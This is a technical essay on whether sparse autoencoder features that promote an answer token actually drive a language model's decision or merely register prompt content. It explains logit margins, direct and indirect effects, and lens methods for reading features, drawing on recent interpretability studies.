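# Do sparse autoencoder features that promote an answer drive the model's decision, or record what the prompt says?

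## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what "driving a decision" means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to describe that activity as a short list of components called features. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and another that activates on discussions of neuroscience. Each feature also has fixed output weights, which anyone with access to the model can use to compute the words the feature would make more likely.

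When a model answers "accept" while a feature that promotes "accept" is active, researchers often conclude that the feature drove the answer. They may be right, but it is also possible that the feature was active only because the question contained the word "accept", and that the model would have given the same answer without the feature.

### From tokens to scores

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current models are mostly transformers, that is, stacks of layers which keep one vector (a list of some thousands of numbers) for every token position. Each layer reads from that vector and adds to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of what happens when one removes parts of a model, write the step at layer $l$ as

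$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $a^l$ is the output of the attention layer, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP, which works on each position separately. Layers can only add, so to remove something an earlier layer wrote, a later layer has to add its negative.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary:

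$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}(z^{L})\,W_U$$

A logit is a token's raw score, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The more the final vector points along a token's column, the higher that token's logit, which is why a direction inside the model can promote a word.

### The autoencoder

Take a vector $x$ from the residual stream at some layer. The sparse autoencoder first computes an activation for each feature $i$:

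$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The encoder direction $e_i$ and the bias $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero (other designs use a different nonlinearity). The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that are active, and something remains that it fails to rebuild:

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's decoder direction, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error. Training reduces both the size of the error and the sum of the activations, and penalizing that sum keeps most activations at zero. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

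The error term deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a decision may depend on the part of the vector that the features miss. In that work, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so the features missed up to 35%. The error was larger in *The Culture Within*, where Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when a prompt makes a false claim about a country's customs. They used published autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and at almost every layer the error was larger than the variation of the vector across prompts.

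*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of directions: an encoder direction that determines when the feature activates, and a decoder direction that the feature adds to the stream when it does. The two need not concern the same word. Templeton and colleagues likewise list two separate things to establish about any feature, that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour accordingly. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and much of the loose talk about features "behind" an answer comes from treating it as if it were.

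### A decision as a margin between two answers

"Decision" needs a meaning that one can measure. Suppose the model must reply with "accept" or "decline". The logit margin is

$$M = \ell_{\text{accept}} - \ell_{\text{decline}}$$

at the token position from which the model produces its answer. A positive margin favours "accept". Because softmax divides every token by the same total, the margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If one counts only the two answers, a margin of 0 means an even split, and a margin of 2 gives "accept" 88%.

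*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses such a logit difference because it is more sensitive than accuracy. A component that always adds half a logit to the right answer may never change which answer the model gives, in which case measuring accuracy would not reveal its effect. But a change in the logit difference need not change the decision. If a feature raises the difference from 3.0 to 3.5, it contributes to the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it.

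The subtraction also matters, because a feature for replies to offers in general might raise "accept" and "decline" by the same amount. It would then contribute nothing to the margin, even if "accept" ranked high among the words it promotes.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens count as an answer. For true-or-false questions, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) averages the logits over several spellings of each answer ("true", "True", "TRUE", with and without a leading space) before subtracting one average from the other. When the answers are whole sentences, Arif and colleagues subtract the log-probability of one sentence from that of the other. These are different quantities, and a feature can matter for one wording but not another.

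### When the model reasons first

The margin at the answer position is a suitable measure for a model that answers immediately with one word. Many models now write out their reasoning first, so the choice may be made before the answer position.

Whether a model writes its reasoning before or after its decision makes some difference by itself. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a paper on models that choose actions, distinguishes think-then-act, in which the decision depends on reasoning the model has already written, from decide-then-explain, in which the explanation comes after the decision and cannot influence it. A mistake in the written reasoning can therefore make the decision worse only in think-then-act.

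But even when a model writes its reasoning first, it may already have a settled preference for one answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B write several lines on simple arithmetic questions and then give a verdict. At each token they computed the log-odds between the two possible verdicts. The preference for the eventual verdict became stable, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared in the text. This preference matched the answer the model went on to give, even when that answer was wrong.

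In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied a reasoning model's choice of whether to call an external tool. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vector, predicted the choice before the model generated its first reasoning token. They then added the average difference between the internal vectors in tool and no-tool cases to the residual stream. At the strongest setting, this turned 79% of GLM-Z1-9B's no-tool cases into tool calls on one benchmark, but undid only 11% of its tool calls on another. The early signal was therefore partly causal, but the size of its effect varied widely.

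The choice does not always come early. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must intervene or abstain, reports that for most of one model's reasoning, probes predicted the choice little better than the text of the prompt did, and became accurate only near the end. With the reasoning mode off, the choice was readable almost perfectly from the start. The timing probably depends on the training and the task, so one has to check each case.

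By the time a reasoning model reaches its answer, its input includes the reasoning it has already written. A feature that promotes "accept" at that point may register a sentence the model wrote two lines earlier, such as "so it makes sense to accept". In that case, the features that shaped the choice were active much earlier, and a margin measured with that text held fixed will not reflect their effect.

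### Four roles for one active feature

In an invented example, a prompt describes a supplier who offers to renew a contract at last year's price. The prompt also includes a company policy to take any renewal without a price rise, and ends with an instruction to accept or decline. The model answers "accept". A feature whose decoder direction raises the logit of "accept" is active at the answer position. The feature could be doing at least four things.

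The feature could just be registering the word "accept" in the question, in which case it would be just as active if the model had declined. It is easy to select such features by accident. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that other researchers' methods would select as "reasoning" features because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text. They then inserted a few tokens associated with these features into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates activated. This is strong evidence against calling them "reasoning features", but a feature that a single word can activate may still affect what the model does.

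Or the feature could hold prompt content that later layers use as evidence. For example, it could represent the sentence about company policy, and later layers could use that information to reach "accept". Prompt content can determine an answer in this way. When Arif and colleagues kept Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the false claim about a custom while it answered, the share of answers that followed the real custom rose from 18% to 58%.

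A feature could also be an internal variable that represents the model's choice. It would be active when the model is going to accept, however the prompt is worded, and later computation would depend on it. Ahmad and colleagues found something close to this among neurons, which are built into the model, unlike autoencoder features. In each of four models, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the true-or-false verdict. The neuron in Llama-3-8B promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so a unit that promotes the answer word can account for much of the decision. But other neurons they selected for the same kind of vocabulary had no effect or worked against the verdict.

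A feature can predict the model's choice without driving it. Arif and colleagues found a feature in Qwen-3.5-27B that was active on 89% of the answers in which the model resisted a false claim and on 37% of those in which it gave in. When they switched the feature off, the rate of resistance stayed at 46.2%.

The remaining possibility is that the feature is a late writer of the answer token. Earlier layers have already settled the decision, and the feature turns the result into the word "accept". Such features do affect the output, and they tend to be in later layers. In the Gemma-2 models, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features that make their own promoted tokens more likely are concentrated in roughly the last third of the layers, while features in the first half mostly detect tokens in the text. Identifying a late writer explains how the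 model outputs its decision, but most people also want to know how it reached that decision.

A feature can both record prompt content and be part of the decision, because the first depends on what activates the feature and the second on what the feature affects. Any sensible answer to the supplier's offer has to depend on the prompt, so something inside the model must register the policy and pass it on. A feature that does this is both prompt content and part of the decision. A feature is not a driver if the answer does not depend on it.

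A circuit is a set of model components together with the connections through which they produce a given behaviour, so a single feature is never a circuit, even when it matters a great deal. The standard example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". According to Makelov and colleagues' summary of earlier work, some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) detect which name occurs twice and where. Other heads pass this information to a last group, which skips the repeated name and copies the remaining one to the output. A researcher who looked only at the copying heads would see components that promote "Mary" but would not learn why they copy "Mary" and not "John".

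### Direct, indirect and total effect

The roles differ in how a feature's influence reaches the margin, and causal analysis has terms for this. As *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) explains, a component can help to produce an answer by directly boosting the right token or by producing something that later components use. Write $f$ for the feature's natural activation and $r(f)$ for the state of everything downstream of it. If one removes the feature, its activation becomes 0 and the downstream state becomes $r(0)$. With the signs arranged so that support for "accept" is positive, the definitions in McGrath and colleagues come to this:

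$$\text{total} = M(f, r(f)) - M(0, r(0))$$

$$\text{direct} = M(f, r(f)) - M(0, r(f))$$

$$\text{indirect} = M(f, r(f)) - M(f, r(0))$$

The total effect is how much the margin falls when we remove the feature and let every later layer respond. The direct effect is how much it falls when we remove only the feature's own contribution to the output and hold all later layers at their original values. The indirect effect is how much it falls when we keep that contribution but give the later layers the values they would have had without the feature. Because layers add their outputs together, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total, apart from the rescaling before the output matrix.

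Suppose the margin in favour of "accept" over "decline" is 1.5 logits. The feature has an activation of 4.0, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 logits directly to that margin, so the direct effect is +0.8. The later layers respond to the feature by reducing the margin by 0.7, so the indirect effect is −0.7 and the total effect is +0.1. Someone who read only the weights and the activation would expect removing the feature to lower the margin to 0.7 and the probability of "accept" from 82% to 67%. Removing it actually lowers the margin to 1.4 and the probability to 80%.

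McGrath and colleagues found such gaps when they compared the two measures for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct measure was larger than the total one for most prompts and layers, and in the middle layers, downstream changes compensated for about 70% of the loss. That figure may not hold for single features.

An indirect effect of −0.7 can arise in two ways, called erasure and self-repair. In erasure, a later layer subtracts 0.7 in the ordinary run and stops when the feature is removed. In self-repair, a later layer contributes nothing in the ordinary run and adds 0.7 only when the feature is missing. The two produce the same indirect effect but differ in how much the feature contributes in the ordinary run. Under erasure, its net contribution is never more than 0.1. Under self-repair, it contributes the full 0.8, and the later layer makes up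 most of that when the feature is removed. In that case, a small total effect shows that the feature is replaceable but doesn't show that it is idle. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair is actually opposition already present in the ordinary run, though their evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task.

A component can have a direct effect on the answer only if it is at the token position where the model answers, because information moves between positions only through attention. A feature that is active on the word "accept" in the middle of the prompt therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero, whatever its decoder direction promotes, and can affect the answer only through later layers.

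A late writer's total effect should therefore be mostly direct, and a bystander's total effect should be near zero. A feature that holds evidence from the prompt and a feature that carries the choice both work largely through later layers, so the three effects on one prompt are not enough to tell them apart. Telling them apart requires changing the prompt. In the supplier case, a feature that holds the policy should stay active when the model declines for some other reason, whereas a feature that carries the choice should not.

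## Choosing features by the tokens they promote

The dictionary for a single layer can hold tens of thousands of features, so a researcher who wants to explain why a model answered "yes" must first narrow the list. The usual filter is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 to see what a model would predict if one read out the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It works on any vector of the right length, including a feature's decoder direction. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and Lin (2024) for that use.

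The procedure needs only the weights of the model and of the autoencoder:

1. Take the decoder direction $d_i$ of each feature.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to it.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Rank the tokens by score.
5. Keep the features whose top tokens (often the top ten) include the answer.

The first three steps amount to

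$$s_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

Liu and Deng give examples from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B. One feature's top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "frozen". Another's are forms of "your", some of them in Lithuanian, Thai and Korean. Such lists take little compute and are easy to read, which probably explains their popularity. But the features that pass the filter are only candidates. Researchers have removed some that promote "Yes" and found no effect. Each step also involves a choice that can change which features pass.

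### Raw scores and contrasts

Take an invented model whose vectors have only three numbers. A feature has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The output direction, or column of $W_U$, is (1, 0.5, 0) for "yes" and (0.2, 0.9, 0) for "no". Leaving normalization aside for the moment, the scores are

$$s_{\text{yes}} = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.0$$

$$s_{\text{no}} = 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.84$$

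The feature raises "no" nearly as much as "yes", so each unit of activation adds only 0.16 to the margin between the two answers. At an activation of 5, it adds 5 to the logit of "yes" but only 0.8 to the margin. Most people would still call it a "yes" feature if no other token scores above 1.0, because "yes" would come first in its list of promoted tokens.

Another feature, with the decoder direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), scores 0.5 on "yes" and −0.38 on "no". It therefore adds 0.88 to the margin per unit of activation, or 4.4 at an activation of 5. It ranks far below the earlier feature by raw score, although it adds five and a half times as much to the margin. More than two fifths of its contribution comes from lowering the score of "no", which a list of promoted tokens doesn't show.

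This problem is likely to be common, because rival answers to a question appear in the same places in text. When a researcher knows the two answers in advance, it therefore makes sense to rank features by the difference $s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$. Taking the difference also removes whatever all tokens share. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) writes each token's output direction as the average direction plus a remainder, and the average cancels in any difference between two tokens. It should cancel, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

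### Normalization

The final normalization in models such as Gemma and Llama divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. When the model runs, this normalization acts on the whole residual stream, and the feature contributes only a small part of that stream. The procedure above normalizes the decoder direction alone, so it divides by the wrong root-mean-square size.

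The divisor rescales every token's score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking of tokens within one feature. The gains can reorder the tokens because they stretch some coordinates more than others. The divisor does change the size of a feature's contribution. If the final residual vector in the example has a root-mean-square size of 4 and all gains are 1, the feature adds 0.2 to the margin instead of 0.8.

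Liu and Deng checked whether normalizing each feature separately distorts their rankings, and found average rank correlations of roughly 0.88 to 0.98 between normalized and unnormalized scores. This is only partly reassuring, because they checked attention scores rather than output tokens, and neither set of scores used the divisor from an actual run.

### Which tokens count as the answer

"Yes" may correspond to several tokens, with or without a capital or a leading space. It makes sense to first check which of them the model produces at the answer position, and then decide whether to pool the rest.

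Ahmad and colleagues average over spellings. One can average the output directions first, so the contributions of different features still add up, but a spelling the model never uses counts as much as the one it always uses. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a study of the Italian model Minerva-7B, take the highest score in each set of tokens and subtract one maximum from the other. This follows the most likely spelling, though the token with the maximum may change from prompt to prompt. To get the total probability of all spellings, one would exponentiate the logits, sum them and take the logarithm, but the result no longer splits neatly into a contribution from each feature.

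Capital letters can mislead in another way. In GPT-2 Small, some features split almost the whole vocabulary in two, promoting tokens that begin with a capital or a space and suppressing the rest. Such a feature would favor "Yes" over "no" even if it had nothing to do with agreement, so one should compare "Yes" with "No".

One can recognize such features from the scores for the whole vocabulary, not just the top ten. Three statistics describe the shape of the distribution: the standard deviation (how far the scores spread), the skewness (whether one tail is longer than the other) and the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). Most features in GPT-2 Small have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a few related tokens far out on the right. High kurtosis with a small spread suggests a feature for a few specific tokens, such as closing brackets. Positive skew often goes with a broader class, such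 as digits or verbs in one tense, while negative skew suggests that the feature mainly suppresses tokens. The features that divide the vocabulary by spaces and capitals typically have two separate humps. The full distribution can also correct a label. For example, one feature's top tokens are all pairs of capital letters, but the full distribution shows that it raises tokens in capitals generally.

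### Direct logit attribution

A score computed from weights describes what a feature would do if it were active, but on a given prompt it may not be. Direct logit attribution therefore multiplies the score by the feature's activation at the answer position:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_i = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sigma}\,(g \odot d_i)\cdot(u_A - u_B)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output directions of the two answers, $g$ holds the learned gains ($\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate), and $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square size of the final residual vector in that run. With $\sigma$ fixed at this value, the contributions of all the features, the decoder's constant, the autoencoder's error and the later layers add up to the margin. In models that pass their logits through a nonlinear function, as Gemma-4 does, they add up to the margin only before that function is applied.

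As Lee and colleagues point out, a feature's activation scales all its token scores by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. But it can change which feature adds the most. The feature worth 0.88 per unit adds 0.44 at an activation of 0.5, less than the 0.8 that the supposed "yes" feature adds at an activation of 5. The effect on the odds also grows faster than the activation. Leaving normalization aside again, the "yes" feature multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by 1.2 at an activation of 1, by 2.2 at 5 and by 5 at 10. A weakly active feature may therefore matter little to the answer even if its top tokens look ideal.

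Attribution can also miss features that matter. An inactive feature always gets a score of zero, even if the model answered "yes" because a feature that usually supports "no" was inactive. A concept may also be spread over several features. Liu and Deng show with simple algebra that if a dictionary represents one direction as the sum of two parallel pieces, each piece gets only its share of the original score. Their argument is about attention, but it applies equally to output tokens. A cutoff applied to each feature separately could then exclude all the pieces, even if their combined contribution is large. Adding up the attribution of related features before applying the cutoff avoids this.

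### How many features have a readable output

Many features have top tokens with no clear connection to one another. To estimate how many, Liu and Deng applied the lens to every feature in published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a feature as "semantic" if it passed three tests. Its top ten tokens had to be similar in spelling, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into another. The embeddings of those tokens had to point in similar directions. The entropy of its top hundred scores had to be low, meaning a few tokens stood out from the rest.

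On average across layers, 24.0% of the features passed all three tests in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages depend heavily on how the tests define a feature that directly predicts output tokens. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test by construction. An eighth of them would pass all three if the tests were independent, and half would if the tests always agreed. When Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the share passing in Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5% to 10.0%.

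The pattern across layers is much more stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features pass, and the share rises to over 50% at the last layer. In both Gemma models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, and the encoder and decoder directions of its features are closely aligned, with an average cosine of about 0.8 over most of the model. An early feature that detects "yes" in the prompt will therefore also appear to promote "yes". This probably explains Gemma's early peak, rather than those features driving the output. Llama has separate matrices, and its early features line up with input tokens but not with output tokens. An early-layer feature selected by the logit lens is therefore especially suspect in a model with a shared matrix, because it may only record what the prompt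 says.

Liu and Deng then tested the labels. Given only a feature's top five tokens, Llama-3-70B matched their classification in about nine cases out of ten, but they included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, leaving out borderline cases. They also tested the effect of removing features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 100 features at each of eight layers per model. They tested each feature on the text where it was most active, and compared every "semantic" feature with a non-semantic one that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its own top token by more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the non-semantic features.

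This is good evidence that the token lists describe something real about the output. I'd treat the result as an upper range for how strongly features act, since each semantic feature was at its peak. The pairs were also uneven, because Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activations, and the size of the removed component depends on both. A change in one token's logit also doesn't establish that the margin between two answers changed.

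### Effects through later layers

The logit lens covers only a feature's direct effect. A feature that works mainly through later layers may have meaningless top tokens and still matter a great deal. Liu and Deng looked for features that could redirect the next layer's attention. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features concentrated at least 95% of their simulated attention on ten other features in at least one attention head, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. In both Gemma models, features without readable tokens tended to have stronger links to attention. A filter based on top tokens therefore tends to discard the features most likely to work indirectly.

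Query Lens, the method of Lee and colleagues, adds the missing paths. Each later block of the model (attention or MLP) passes on what it receives and adds a response of its own. For a small change in its input, that response is approximately linear, and a matrix $J^k$, the Jacobian, describes it. The effect of one unit of activation on the margin is then

$$(u_A - u_B)\cdot T\,d_i, \qquad T = \prod_{k}(I + J^k)$$

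where the product runs over all later blocks and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Keeping only $I$ gives the logit lens. The other terms correspond to routes through one or more later blocks.

Suppose that later blocks in the invented model increase the "yes" feature's contribution to the first coordinate by half and reduce its contribution to the second by three quarters. Its direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) then reaches the output as (0.9, 0.2, 0). The score on "yes" is still 1.0, but the score on "no" drops from 0.84 to 0.36, so the feature adds 0.64 to the margin per unit instead of 0.16. The logit lens would give the correct score for "yes" but understate the feature's effect on the margin by a factor of four.

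Lee and colleagues also examine a feature's encoder direction. They propagate it backward through the earlier blocks to the embeddings and rank the tokens that would most increase the feature's activation if they replaced the current one. The resulting list of tokens that activate the feature may differ from the list of tokens it promotes.

They tested both lists on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-3-270M, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B. On the encoder side, Query Lens identified 14% to 39% of the tokens that most strongly activated a feature in real sentences, while the plain lens applied to the encoder identified less than 8%. On the output side, they strengthened each feature after neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. The logit lens's top 25 included 6% to 13% of those tokens, and Query Lens's included 9% to 15%.

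The improvement on the output side is modest, and even the better lens recovers only two to four of the 25 tokens. The measure may be part of the reason, since a token that already ranks near the top can hardly rise further, however much the feature raises its logit. Fixing the activation at a high value and recording the change in logits did nearly as well in the three newer models, though a low value worked better in GPT-2 Small. Query Lens also depends on the reference text used to compute the Jacobians, and it is accurate only for small changes, so it may be inaccurate when an activation goes from 5 to 0.

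### Words with more than one sense

A token has one output direction, whatever it means in context. In the supplier example, "decline" means to refuse, but elsewhere it means to fall. A feature for falling prices might promote "decline" along with "drop" and "decrease". If it were active in the supplier prompt, it would raise the logit of "decline" and lower the margin for "accept", but it would be wrong to call it a refusal feature because it has nothing to do with refusing.

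He and colleagues address this by training a sparse autoencoder on the output directions themselves. Each direction becomes a sum of shared components, which they call readout features:

$$u_t = \mu + \sum_j c_{t,j}\,q_j + r_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average output direction, $q_j$ is a component, $c_{t,j}$ is the amount of it in token $t$, and $r_t$ is what remains. For any vector $h$ that reaches the output matrix, the margin splits accordingly:

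$$M = \sum_j (c_{A,j} - c_{B,j})\,(h\cdot q_j) + h\cdot(r_A - r_B)$$

On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens in Qwen3.5-2B puts "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The components contribute 20.43 and the remainder −0.06. The largest contributions come from components whose top tokens concern software defects, so the score reflects the software sense of "bug". He et al. decompose whole residual vectors, but the formula is linear, so a feature's decoder direction could replace $h$ to show which sense of "decline" the feature promotes.

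They tested this on sentences with ambiguous words. Using eight components per sense, they identified the intended sense with a balanced accuracy of 90% in Qwen3.5-2B and 80% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with about 41% after shuffling the training labels. A simple classifier on the full vector was more accurate, so the components' advantage is their readable labels.

The method is weakest when a decision is close. Across five models, the components alone favored the correct token in every comparison of the top token with the vocabulary average, but in only 82% of comparisons of the top token with the runner-up. Separately trained dictionaries can also divide the same score differently.

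### The Jacobian lens

Query Lens follows a feature's effect on one reference text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that averages such effects over many texts. For layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial z^{L}_{t'}}{\partial z^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

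which is the average response of the final residual stream at position $t'$ to a small change at position $t$. The average covers a thousand prompts and, within each, the position of the change and all the positions after it. To use the lens on a feature, one replaces $d_i$ with $J_\ell d_i$ before normalizing.

This makes features in earlier layers easier to read, because the Jacobian lens corrects for changes in what a direction means from layer to layer, whereas the logit lens treats that meaning as fixed. Even with the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

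It also changes what "promote" means. A feature can score highly on "yes" because it tends to make the model write "yes" several sentences later, which is irrelevant to a one-word answer. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version restricted to the present token and report qualitatively similar results. That version is the more natural choice for studying a margin. Still, a highly ranked word may not be a candidate answer. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although neither was in the prompt or the reply.

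The averaging is a more serious problem for explaining decisions, because a decision depends on the particular context. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. A feature that supports "yes" in half of all contexts and "no" in the other half would have an average effect on the margin near zero, yet it could determine the answer every time.

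Davide and Collovà provide some causal evidence for directions obtained in this way. They gave Minerva-7B prompts that assumed a false fact, and studied 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood while the true answer still ranked highly in the Jacobian lens. Removing the false answer's lens direction from the later-middle layers restored the true answer in 11 cases, while removing a random direction or an unrelated word's direction restored it in none. But removing the direction that promotes a word should make the model less likely to say it, whether or not the model made its choice in those layers. They also report that the intervention works with the plain output direction, so the result is not specific to the Jacobian lens.

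The lens also depends on the text used to compute the average. He and colleagues fitted versions on English and on Chinese text and applied them to identical residual vectors. In Ministral-3-8B, the two versions gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while versions fitted on different texts in the same language differed on 1% to 10%. Often the top tokens differed only in language. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, one version gave "London" and the other its Chinese name, with the same readout feature contributing most to both. A researcher who keeps only features with "yes" among their top tokens could therefore get a different list by changing only the fitting text. The margin between two fixed answers may be more stable, but He and colleagues did not test it.

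## Checking whether the promoted tokens are the words the feature reads

A feature can have "yes" among its top promoted tokens simply because it detects "yes" in the text, as happens in Gemma's early layers. Ruling this out requires checking separately which tokens activate the feature and which become more likely when the feature is stronger.

### Why a shared matrix gives back the input

A language model's input matrix has one vector for each token, called the token's embedding. When the model reads token $t$, it places the embedding $w_t$ in the residual stream. With weight tying, the model uses the same matrix for input and output, so the embedding is also the token's output direction, $u_t = w_t$.

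In the first layers, the stream at a token's position still consists largely of that token's embedding. An autoencoder trained on the stream has to rebuild it, so a feature that activates on $t$ will tend to have a decoder direction close to $w_t$. Leaving out the final normalization, the lens score of any token $v$ follows in two lines, with $\alpha$ a positive number:

$$d_i \approx \alpha\,w_t$$

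$$s_v = d_i\cdot u_v \approx \alpha\,w_t\cdot w_v$$

An embedding usually has a larger dot product with itself than with other embeddings, so $t$ tends to get the top score, followed by tokens with similar embeddings, such as the same word with a capital letter. The derivation does not depend on what the model will write next.

With separate matrices, the second line becomes $\alpha\,w_t\cdot u_v$, and there is no reason for $t$ to come first. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared the two vectors of each token in models with separate matrices. The average cosine was 0.012 in one version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the vectors pointed in practically unrelated directions. Fitting a linear map from one set of vectors to the other raised the cosine in OLMo to 0.574. Later layers could therefore do part of this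 mapping, but the logit lens leaves them out.

The score in the second line describes a real effect, since a feature close to $w_t$ raises the logit of $t$ at its own position, as does the embedding itself. But text rarely repeats a word immediately, so the later layers of a trained model have to cancel or outweigh that increase. The feature therefore has a positive direct effect on the logit of $t$ and probably a negative indirect one.

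A feature that is active only on the word "yes" in the question does not directly promote "yes" as the answer. At the answer position, early token detectors respond to the token there, such as the colon after "Answer".

The derivation applies to autoencoders trained on the residual stream. An autoencoder trained on an MLP's output reconstructs only what that MLP adds, which may not include the embedding.

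### Which models share the matrix

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) proposed sharing the matrix because doing so improved the predictions of the recurrent networks of the time. Sharing also saves parameters, which matters most in small models. According to Lopardo and colleagues, GPT-2 and Gemma share the matrix and Llama 3 does not. Qwen3 shares it in models with up to 4 billion parameters, but not in those with 8 billion or more.

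A model's family name doesn't reliably indicate whether it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* lists shared embeddings for both the 1B and 3B models, but the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which many feature studies use, doesn't share them. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) names Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as other small models that share the matrix, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as models that don't. Anyone can check an open model by comparing its two matrices.

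When a model shares one matrix between input and output, the output job dominates. Lopardo and colleagues compared a version of OLMo-1B that shares the matrix with one that doesn't. After a linear alignment, the shared matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the other model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. This is probably because about 70% of the shared matrix's training signal came from the output side during the first thousand steps. When they multiplied the input side's signal by five, the matrix became slightly more like an input matrix.

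When a model uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, the vector that represents "yes" as input already resembles a direction that promotes "yes" as output. This should make the token lists of early features especially clean. Lopardo and colleagues also fitted a tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a learned correction for each layer, and measured how far its predictions were from the model's final output. At the input layer, the gap was about 9.2 bits with the shared matrix and 7.0 bits without it. The size of the difference is uncertain because they had only one training run of each kind and the training data differed somewhat.

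### An input score and an output score

Arad and colleagues devised a test that gives each feature two numbers, both based on the feature's top twenty tokens under the logit lens, a list they call $\ell$.

The input score measures how often the tokens that activate the feature are on that list. They took between 20 and 100 sentences per feature from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and recorded the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the collection of those tokens, the score is

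$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

If 41 of 50 such tokens are on the list, the input score is 0.82.

The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to write a token on the list:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".
2. Record the activation $a_{\max}$ of the most active feature in that layer.
3. Add $10\,a_{\max}$ to the activation of the feature under study and let the later layers run.
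4. Find the token $\ell^*$ on the list that the model now ranks highest, and record its rank $r$ and its probability $p$.

With $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the rank-weighted probability and the score are

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{strengthened}} - P_{\text{original}}$$
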